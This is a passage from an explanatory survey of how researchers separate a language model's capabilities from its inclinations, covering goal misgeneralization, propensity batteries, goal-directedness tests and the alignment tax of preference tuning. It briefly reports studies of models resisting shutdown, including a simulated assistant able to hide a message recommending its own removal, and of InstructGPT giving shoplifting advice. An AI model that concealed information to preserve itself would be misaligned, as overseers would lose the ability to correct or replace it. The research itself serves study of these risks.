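Under Shah and colleagues' definition, lightly tuning a model to a user's values cannot add much capability. If an hour of tuning gets a model to write good legal letters for the first time, it was already capable of writing them, since an hour was enough. Light tuning can remove a capability only by making the old behaviour hard to recover. If the model stops writing formal letters after an hour of tuning for a user who hates formality, but another hour brings them back, it never lost the capability.

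The argument doesn't show that light tuning adds nothing. Suppose "quickly" means with at most 100 training examples. A model that would need 150 to learn to draft a will doesn't yet count as capable of drafting one. If a user tunes it on 60 relevant examples, it needs only 90 more, so it does count as capable. The argument also doesn't cover an assistant that keeps adapting to one user for years, because many small changes can add up to a large one. A hundred rounds of 100 examples each make 10,000 examples.

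The definition partly settles the matter, because it counts anything a model learns quickly as something it could already do. But it doesn't determine what a model will learn quickly or whether a lost behaviour will come back. If the courier robot's shortcuts are gone from its memory, the definition won't restore them in an afternoon. Researchers also have to test whether language models that lose points after preference tuning regain them this easily.

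Fine-tuning can involve a lot of training. OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning versions of its language model GPT-3 on 100 billion tokens of code. The version with 12 billion weights had solved almost none of the problems in a set of programming tests, and after fine-tuning it solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt. Chen and colleagues report that this fine-tuning took about as much computation as the model's original training, so the improvement is not evidence that GPT-3 could already solve those problems. They also found that starting from GPT-3 made training faster but gave no better final results than starting from an untrained network.

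Chen and colleagues' conditions exclude techniques that add new abilities, so they don't count every ability that appears quickly as one the model already had. But this exclusion makes the conditions partly circular, because a researcher applying them must already know which techniques reveal an ability and which create it.

### How quick is quick?

A model can learn something quickly without having had it stored beforehand. Suppose a caretaker tells a model the four-digit code for a door. The model needs only one sentence to be able to give the code, but so does a similar model that certainly didn't have the code stored. The first model's speed is therefore no evidence either way about whether it had the code already. Comparing it with a blank network wouldn't help, because a blank network would first have to learn English.

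*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a test for whether a model already had a behaviour before finetuning. Researchers briefly train a random fraction of the model's weights, usually for 100 steps, and measure how much of the behaviour appears compared with training all the weights. They do the same with control models of similar size that they believe lack the behaviour. If the behaviour appears more easily in the first model than in the controls, it was probably already there. Suitable controls may be hard to find for an ability that every large model has to some degree.

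Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples. The model's loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer, so a model that gives "yes" and "no" equal chances has a loss of 1 bit. Their measure is

EDL = Σ (loss on each example before training on it − average loss on new examples after training)

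where the sum runs over the training examples. Suppose two models start by guessing on a set of yes-or-no questions, and both end up answering every question correctly and with certainty. One guesses on the first 10 examples and gets the rest right, so its EDL is 10 bits. The other guesses on the first 1,000, so its EDL is 1,000 bits. Their scores were the same before and after training, but the first probably needed only a hint about what to do, while the second had to learn the subject.

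Donoway and colleagues add that a model can also improve early in training by learning the format of the answers rather than acquiring the ability. A low number of bits doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. For example, a model that doesn't know a door code with 10,000 possible values needs only about 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,000) to learn it.

Small adjustments can also have large effects on test scores. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider training that raises a model's reward but penalizes it for moving away from its original probabilities. If the training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer y to a given prompt is

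q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where p(y) is its original probability, R(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a good answer starts out 100 times less likely than a bad one, earns 1 more unit of reward, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies its probability relative to the bad answer by e⁵, or about 148, so it ends up about 1.5 times as likely. The model now usually prefers the good answer, which it could already produce. If p(y) is 0, no reward can raise it.

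Language models give almost every string of tokens some tiny probability. If any nonzero probability counted as ability, they could already do anything one can do in writing, and so could a program that picks tokens at random. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within limits on sampling, search and computation. They use "elicitation" for training that makes behaviour already within those limits more likely, and "creation" for training that brings new behaviour within them.

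Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. If further training raised its first-attempt score to 70%, it might only have made Codex more reliable on problems it could already solve. Still, a user who cannot run the tests that identify a working program may not know which of the 100 programs to use.

Whether a model counts as able to do a task can depend on how many attempts researchers allow. A model that answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 100 attempts, but is almost certain to give one in 10,000. Li and Liu accept that what is within reach depends on such choices. They also describe tasks where more attempts hardly help. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, a complete proof would appear about once in ten billion attempts.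 Rewarding each correct step, or searching through partial proofs, can make the complete proof reachable. Reinforcement learning combined with such methods can create capabilities, so the argument about light tuning doesn't apply to it.

A failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a better prompt or a little tuning brings out the behaviour, and a control model doesn't show it as easily, the model probably had the capability. If nothing brings it out, the capability may be missing, or the researchers may have tried the wrong prompts.

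### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, a system trained with correct feedback keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues add that the system must still be capable of pursuing the intended goal in that situation.

In one experiment, an agent had to move around obstacles in a simulated 3D landscape and visit coloured spheres in the right order. It wasn't told the order, but it received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe its past rewards. During training, it sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and received one penalty after another.

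In a separate test, researchers turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. It still scored higher than the agent with the misleading partner, since doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1. The agent with the misleading partner had kept its skill, so low scores alone would be a poor guide to which agent had lost its ability.

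The upside-down agent would presumably recover at once if someone turned the picture the right way up. Whether it is still capable depends on whether turning the picture counts as tuning the agent or changing the setting. The agent with the misleading partner clearly still knows how to navigate. To pursue the intended goal, it would also have to work out the right order from its rewards, and good navigation doesn't prove that it can.

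In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found a similar failure in the video game CoinRun. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end.

The agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the agent also had a second part, called the critic, trained to estimate future reward, and the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall. Neither the critic nor the part that chose the agent's moves had learned to treat the coin as the goal.

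Agents trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels were much more likely to go for it. This suggests that the original agent lacked the right goal more than the necessary skill. But Langosco and colleagues trained new agents for this comparison, so it is only indirect evidence of how quickly the original agent could have learned.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to calculate whether an agent had a wrong goal or had lost a skill. In a small grid world, they compared how well two explanations predicted an agent's path, one that it was heading for some square and the other that it was following a fixed set of moves. The probability that it was heading for a square was 0.9999 for an agent that went to where its goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The method needs a list of possible goals and a judgement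 of how likely each one is, and they say it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

Language models can show the same pattern without any change to their weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" Once told that 6 is 6, it answered 8. It could add, but the examples had led it to ask a question first.

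A less certain example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. GPT-3, which had no such tuning, replied to the same question with a list of other questions. Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT had seen mostly innocent questions in training and so learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its annotators to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the model had learned what they rewarded.

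### When a wrong goal looks like lost ability

In these experiments, skill and goal are easy to separate because anyone can watch the agent jump over an obstacle on its way to the wrong place. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objects that in real settings a wrong goal often leads to a failure of capability. For example, researchers built a system to recognize skin cancer in photographs and found that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. A system that has learned to look for rulers will do badly on photographs without them, and a doctor will just think it is bad at diagnosis.

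Hadshar adds that all the examples found for the review came from demonstrations, some with crude differences between training and testing. Researchers could observe only the systems' behaviour, so nobody could establish what goal the systems had learned, if any. Shah and colleagues also say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

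The definitions still help with the skin cancer system, but they don't guarantee that it had the ability it seemed to lack. If it could classify most of the training photographs correctly by looking for rulers, it may never have learned what a malignant lesion looks like. The wrong goal would then explain why it lacked the ability, much as training for speed alone left the courier robot unable to avoid tolls. Shah and colleagues list the system's capability as detecting image features, which is much less than the ability to diagnose cancer.

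A researcher could test whether the system had learned anything about cancer, or only about rulers, by briefly retraining it on photographs without rulers and doing the same with a similar network that had never seen a skin lesion. If the system learned much faster than the other network, it had probably already picked up something about cancer. If both learned at the same rate, correcting the system's goal would mean teaching it to diagnose cancer almost from the beginning.

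## Can capability and inclination be measured separately?

Some researchers try to separate capability from inclination using only a model's ordinary answers, without retraining it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, starts from the observation that an inclination can be too strong as well as too weak. A person can be too cautious or too reckless, but being better at arithmetic doesn't make anyone get sums wrong.

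### Too cautious or too reckless

Psychologists who design exams often describe capability with a rising curve. It gives the chance that someone answers a question correctly:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If a = 1, two more points of ability raise this to 88%, and two fewer lower it to 12%.

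Now suppose someone has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious person takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so only someone in between makes the best choice. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a band of propensities, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, within which success is likely. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one to get a hill:

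P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

In this formula θ is the strength of the propensity. The remaining two numbers depend on r, which is half the width of the band:

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 ÷ σ(a′r)²

Without these adjustments, the hill would be too low over a narrow band, peaking at only 39% for a band from 0 to 1 with a = 1. A narrow band doesn't make a question hard for someone with the right inclination. Suppose a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot holds $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot held $200, only a strong preference would. Someone with no preference gets both questions right, so both hills should reach 100%. The factor A brings both peaks to 100%, and a′ keeps the chance at the edges of the band close to 50%.

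If a band runs from −2 to 4 and a = 1, then r is 3, a′ is about 1.396 and A is about 1.031. At θ = 4, the chance of success is 1.031 × σ(8.37) × σ(0), or about 0.52. The table compares this hill with the curve when the upper limit is removed.

| Strength of propensity (θ) | Success with band −2 to 4 | Success with no upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
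| 4 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

In this model, a capability is a propensity with no upper limit. As the upper limit grows, the falling curve and A both approach 1, and a′ approaches a. This leaves σ(a(θ − l)), the capability curve with l as the difficulty.

This result describes the shape of curves and doesn't show that arithmetic and willingness to take risks work the same way inside a language model. The shape can also depend on the test. In a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, a greater willingness to guess never lowers the score, so it behaves like a capability. If wrong answers lose marks, it has an upper limit, beyond which more guessing lowers the score.

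### Moving models along the scale

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, sociability, and ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to give opinions on things one knows nothing about). They wrote 1,412 multiple-choice questions with the help of AI and kept them easy, so that a wrong answer would usually reflect an inclination. In one question, a driver replacing a broken-down car can choose a red one that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9, or a yellow one that does 21.2. Yellow is the best choice, but a model with a strong preference for red or blue will get the question wrong.

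OpenAI's GPT-4.1 estimated the band for each question using a written guide. It worked outwards from 0, checking at each level whether an agent with that bias would still probably choose correctly. The researchers then estimated each tested model's propensity, θ, as the value that made its right and wrong answers most probable. For example, if a model fails questions with an upper limit of 1 but passes those with an upper limit of 2, its propensity probably lies between 1 and 2.

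To check the scale, the researchers prompted twelve language models to show each propensity at seven levels, from −3 to +3. They then calculated the correlation between the prompted and measured levels, where 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line. Of the 48 correlations, 37 were at least 0.9. The scale worked worst for sociability, where only four of the twelve models reached 0.9. The correlation for NVIDIA's Nemotron was only 0.12, partly because its measured level was +2.74 when it was prompted for −3.

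The prompts help explain the high correlations. The +2 prompt for risk aversion is an instruction to take the safe option unless the risky one is worth more than twice as much on average, or the safe one means a significant loss. A model that follows instructions well will move along the scale as asked. The experiment shows that the scale can detect when a prompt deliberately shifts a model's choices, but not that a model has a stable attitude to risk in other situations. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored −2.79 without a prompt, which is strongly risk-seeking. With a prompt to have no preference either way, it scored +1.33.

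When a model doesn't move along the scale, the result is also hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 stayed on the cautious side of ultracrepidarianism even when prompted to overreach. The test was designed to keep capability from affecting the results, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have either resisted the instruction or lacked the ability to follow it.

### Do propensities help to predict success?

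If inclinations matter, information about them should improve predictions of which questions a model will get right. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained one statistical predictor on 18 ratings of what each question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of science, and another on the same ratings plus the question's propensity bands. They compared the two on six existing benchmarks, including law school and college admission tests, none of which was designed to measure a propensity.

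They scored the predictors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A predictor that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

On benchmarks that the predictor had not seen in training, the propensity bands raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, or 19 more correctly ordered pairs in every 1,000. AUROC improved for 10 of the 12 models. If the bands made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 7 times in 1,000 (p = 0.0068). On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

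A separate test used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. A model that always tries to answer will fail on that half, so ultracrepidarianism should affect the results. Adding bands for ultracrepidarianism raised average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on which way the prompts had pushed the models. Even in this favourable case, most of the predictive power came from the capability ratings.

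These gains are real but small. The predictors also used the propensities that each question calls for, not the propensities measured in each model. The results support the idea that success depends on more than a question's difficulty, but they are weaker evidence that a model's measured risk aversion predicts what it will do elsewhere. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social situations, but they have not yet tested this.

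### From four propensities to 28

In October 2026, a team including several of the same researchers released *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which covers 28 propensities with 8,376 questions. The propensities include risk aversion, a need for power and the five main dimensions of human personality. Ten are basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, such as benevolence, tradition and security, and these come closest to what people usually mean by a user's values.

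One language model wrote the questions and recorded the intended band for each. Another estimated the bands without seeing those records. The intended and estimated bands matched exactly for 30.5% of questions, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. Agreement was lowest for universalism, a concern for the welfare of all people and nature, where only 54.4% were within one level. Both models worked from the same written guide, so even perfect agreement would not prove that the guide was right.

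The intended band of every question also extends to one end of the scale, so no single question penalizes both too little and too much of a propensity. Researchers can still find a model's position by combining questions that exclude opposite ends. They have not yet done so for any model, so the battery offers materials for measuring values but no evidence yet about models' values.

How often a model does something may also not show which propensity is responsible. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, consider a model that rarely interferes when people try to shut it down. It may have little tendency to protect itself, or it may rarely interfere with any process that people have set up. Researchers can test this by varying whether interference would work. If the model interferes more often when it could prevent the shutdown, that is evidence that it tends to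 protect itself.

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, applied this approach to 23 models in 11 simulated situations. In one, an assistant that sorted messages for a chief executive could hide a message recommending its own removal. The researchers varied 12 features of each situation independently and collected more than 600,000 responses. Half of the features, such as whether the model faced replacement, should matter to an agent pursuing a goal strategically. The others included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups predicted misbehaviour about equally well, so a single alarming result would be poor evidence of a hidden goal. One of the most influential features was whether the prompt gave the model a goal, which matters to anyone who tunes a model by writing a user's aims into its prompt.

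### Does a model use the skills it has?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure an inclination that applies to any task. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its skills − random result)

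where each result is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its skills allow, and 0 means that it does no better than acting at random. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its skills.

In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower from two of the available blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Averaging four measurements halves the error, so a careful model measures each block several times.

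With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair about 17.5 cm. Suppose a model could average 17 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, but averages 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. Another model measures so poorly that it could average at most 16 cm, and it does. It scores 1, although its towers are shorter.

To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues test its skills separately. For the tower task, they ask it to do nothing but estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. Then they run a simulation:

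1. Take the true heights of a set of blocks.
2. Add an error to each, drawn at random from those the model made.
3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest.
4. Record the true height of a tower made from them.

The average over 10,000 simulations is the expected result with full use of the model's measuring skill.

Another task gives the model the blocks' heights and asks for two towers as close in height as possible. The model has to think of arrangements, work out their heights and pick the best. A harder version also makes the model build the towers, while 20% of its actions change at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

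Most models performed worse than their skills allowed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a remark that it should probably take more measurements, but it measured each block only once and built poor towers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan.

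In an online discussion titled *GDM paper*, the researcher Thomas Kwa says that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored above 95% on the test and GPT-4 scored above 70%. He concludes that the test is nearly too easy to show whether later models are more goal-directed. All eight models tested are now old, and the experiment left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The method is still useful because it can score a weak model higher than a strong one.

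Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But encouragement removed only part of the shortfall, so the rest may have had another cause.

A low score need not mean that a model isn't goal-directed, because the test measures only its pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. Tuning a model for a user who dislikes delays could have the same effect. The model would build worse towers and score lower, but it might measure a single block as well as before.

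The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it makes little effort on the small task too, the researchers will underestimate its skill and its score will be too high. They infer capability only from performance under conditions where they expect the model to do its best.

### Skills that fail in combination

A more serious difficulty is that combining skills may itself require skill. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has to work out how much a woman earns each day from selling eggs. It must add up the eggs she uses, subtract them from the total and multiply the remainder by the price. The model fails even when told how many eggs she uses, but succeeds when also told how many are left. It can do the multiplication when that is the only step, but not when it must subtract first.

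An and colleagues tested six small models on problems in mathematics and reasoning about time, and found that models with similar overall scores could fail at very different points. They warn that testing each skill in isolation can overstate what a model can do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, similarly reports that agents satisfying most of a plan's individual requirements often fail to produce a plan that satisfies all of them.

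Some of this is arithmetic, since a model that meets each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time will meet all ten only 35% of the time. The block simulations account for this buildup of errors, but not for a model that measures less accurately because it also has to plan. Everitt and colleagues would count that loss of accuracy as a lack of goal-directedness, even if the model was using all the skill it had.

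The researchers tried to rule out one version of this problem, that models do worse when there is more text to read. They led the Gemini models through the small tasks one at a time in a single conversation, then asked for the towers. The models generally did better than when they had to organize the work themselves, so the length of the text was not the main cause. But a model led through the steps also doesn't have to decide what to do next or when to stop, so it could have improved because it made more effort or because it had less to organize. The transcripts give some support to the researchers' interpretation, since the models nearly always had the right approach but took too few measurements.

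Testing a tuned model's skills separately can make a lost capability look like a changed inclination. Suppose a courier robot still remembers its shortcuts and can still read a map, but has lost the ability to combine the two to plan a fast route. It would pass a separate test of each skill, so an engineer might wrongly conclude that it had stopped trying to save time.

### Comparing a model's moves with its own map

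An agent can also fully pursue a goal and fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They gave it text mazes 7 to 15 squares wide and asked it to reach a goal one step at a time. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model's position and the goal in roughly the right area but was worse at finding walls.

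The researchers then judged each move against both the true maze and the reconstructed one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true maze were right in the reconstruction, so in those cases the model may have been heading for the goal with a faulty map. This share ranged from 88.4% in mazes with few walls to 37.4% in those with the most. Some matches will occur by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open space.

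Another experiment found an inclination that barely affected the success rate. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It could clearly reach the goal, but something other than the instruction was also influencing its path.

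The reconstructed map may not be the one that guides the model's moves. Altering the model's activity in a single layer, at the points in the text the researchers had used for the reconstruction, did not change its moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, at certain other points. A probe can find information that a model contains but doesn't use in that form.

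Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that neither behaviour nor internal activity allows an objective measurement of goal-directedness. They ask, among other things, what exactly counts as a goal. The block and maze experiments avoid part of this difficulty because the researchers choose the goal and measure progress towards it. An engineer tuning a model for a known user can do the same, but must still decide which failures to attribute to a lack of skill.

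In some tasks, even researchers with access to the model's internal activity could not separate capability from inclination. Arghal and colleagues also tried mazes whose layout stayed hidden until the model got close. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. The researchers dropped these mazes from the main study because they could not tell whether the models were failing to pursue the goal or just couldn't find their way.

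## Does training on human preferences make language models less capable?

Preference tuning can lower a language model's scores on tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following. The drop ranges from almost nothing to more than 16 points, and some scores rise. A lower score can mean that the model has lost an ability and would have to relearn it. It can also mean that the ability is hidden and a better prompt or a little training would bring it back, or that the model is using its skill for something else, such as pleasing the user. Few researchers who report a drop test which of these happened.

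### The reward and the penalty

Preference tuning by reinforcement learning usually tries to maximize the average value of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y given x) ÷ π₀(y given x))

as Zhu, Xie and colleagues explain in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025). Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the reward, which stands for how much people would like the answer. π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability the starting model gave to it. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how far the model has moved from where it started. β sets the price of moving.

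Suppose a model gives a blunt answer 80% of the time and a friendly one 20% of the time, and the friendly answer earns 1 more unit of reward. The best policy gives the friendly answer about 40% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if β is 0.1.

Training on a reward can harm other skills because it changes weights that those skills also use. The reward can also be wrong. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, explain that without a penalty for moving too far from the original model, the model being trained may drift into incoherent text that scores well because of flaws in the reward model.

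The penalty protects the starting model's behaviour, but training measures the divergence only on the prompts it uses. If none of them involve arithmetic, the model can get worse at arithmetic without increasing the penalty. A high β also preserves the starting model's faults along with its skills, including bad habits that the user wanted to change.

### Where the alignment tax got its name

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant, for the term "alignment tax". People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but preference tuning had made it worse at some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI's researchers then mixed some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning, which recovered much,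 but not all, of the loss.

This remedy addresses part of what the penalty misses, because the model keeps training on text unrelated to the preferences. But it keeps the model from getting worse during training, so it doesn't show whether a model that had already got worse could quickly recover.

### Turning the tuning up and down

Zhu and colleagues built models whose preference tuning can be made stronger or weaker after training. They added one extra layer at the bottom of each model, which at first changed nothing, and trained only that layer on preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then calculates two scores for every possible next token, one with the extra layer and one without it, and mixes them:

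mixed score = λ × tuned score + (1 − λ) × original score

At λ = 0 the model behaves as it did before preference tuning, and at λ = 1 it behaves as trained. At λ = 2 it moves twice as far from the original model as training moved it, so a token with an original score of 1 and a tuned score of 1.5 gets a mixed score of 2. In theory, setting λ = 2 approximates training with half the β.

The table shows the results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

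| λ | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.01 | 82.22 | 54.29 | 56.37 |
| 0.5 | 60.05 | 77.75 | 54.83 | 57.26 |
| 1 | 60.65 | 72.71 | 56.90 | 58.44 |
| 1.5 | 57.92 | 68.99 | 59.98 | 59.59 |
| 2 | 54.74 | 65.50 | 61.07 | 61.05 |

The largest drop in mathematics, Qwen's fall from 82.22 to 65.50, occurred at twice the strength of the actual training. At the trained strength (λ = 1), the same preferences lowered Qwen's mathematics score by 9.5 points and raised Llama's by 3.6. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen lost only about 1 point at λ = 1 and Llama hardly changed.

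Setting λ back to 0 restores every original score, but only because Zhu and colleagues kept the original layers frozen inside the new model. An ordinary fine-tuned model has no such setting. Nobody retrained the tuned Qwen to see how quickly its mathematical performance would recover.

Zhu and colleagues tested recovery in one small case. The tuned model was given a puzzle about five parked cars and correctly identified the secretary. When next asked for the car colours in order from last to first, it listed ten generally popular car colours. When they added "According to the above passage" to the request, the model put the five colours in the right order. It could still use the puzzle, but no longer referred back to it without being told to.

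On a test of conversations, Qwen's score for the second question fell from 7.01 out of 10 to 6.70 at λ = 1 and 5.58 at λ = 2. The researchers blame the preference data, which contained only single questions and answers. But when they trained all of Qwen's weights on the same preferences, the score rose to 7.80, so the data alone cannot explain the drop. The extra layer may be partly responsible.

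### Choosing which preferences to train on

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues showed that much of the tax can depend on which preferences a model learns from, and how many. They used direct preference optimization to train two models on tens of thousands of pairs of answers in which people had marked the more helpful or more harmless one. They then repeated the training with 5% of the pairs, chosen either at random or by their own method. The table gives the results of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, on the helpfulness data.

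| Test | Before | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 83.6 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| Average of the five | 76.9 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
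| Agreement with people's preferences | 61.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 66.3 |

The last row is the share of new pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the other. The model learned people's preferences slightly better from the selected pairs than from all the pairs, and lost 0.9 points on the general tests instead of 5.4. Training on a random 5% of the pairs cut the loss to 2.1 points, so more than half of the improvement came from using less data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 2.3 points with all the pairs, 1.1 with a random 5% and 0.4 with the selected pairs.

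Kim and colleagues' method uses three criteria to judge a pair of answers. The first is that the original model should assign both answers about the same probability per token. When they divided the data into fifths by this measure, training on the fifth closest to equal lowered the model's general ability by 0.08 points. Training on the fifth furthest from equal lowered it by 3.48 points and taught the model less about people's preferences.

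The two answers should also be about the same length. Direct preference optimization adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens in each answer, and trains the model to widen the gap between the preferred answer's total and the rejected answer's. If tuning raised every token's log-probability by 0.01, a preferred answer of 400 tokens would gain 4 and a rejected one of 100 tokens would gain 1. This gap of 3 comes entirely from length, so the model can widen the gap without learning anything about quality.

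Finally, the pair should use different vocabulary from the general tests. This difference mainly affected how well the model learned the preferences. Training on the fifth of the data least like the tests improved the model's agreement with people by 3.8 points, compared with 1.7 points for the fifth most like them.

With all the pairs, Llama lost 2 to 3 points on the multiple-choice tests (MMLU and ARC-Challenge) and 4 to 10 on the tests that required written answers. Tuning may have changed how the model writes more than what it knows, but a small loss of skill at each step of a written solution would produce the same pattern. Kim and colleagues did not try to recover the lost points with prompts or further training, so their results show how to avoid the loss but not what it consists of.

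### Less variety and worse calibration

A model can keep its scores but give less varied answers. Suppose someone asks for a name for a cat, and the starting model gives each of ten names a probability of 10%. If one name earns 0.5 more reward than the rest and β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 0.1, the best policy multiplies that name's probability relative to the others by e⁵, or about 148. The trained model then suggests that name 94% of the time, although people liked it only slightly more.

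In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) cite earlier research that found a significant drop in variety after training on human feedback. They also cite theoretical work concluding that the usual objective produces this drop by design and favours whatever most people prefer. If most annotators like short, cheerful answers, the tuned model may rarely produce the long, dry ones that a user with unusual tastes would choose.

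In the cat example, the model can still produce the other nine names, because the formula never reduces a probability to 0. A user who asks for ten different names might well get all of them, but one who repeats the original question will usually get the same name.

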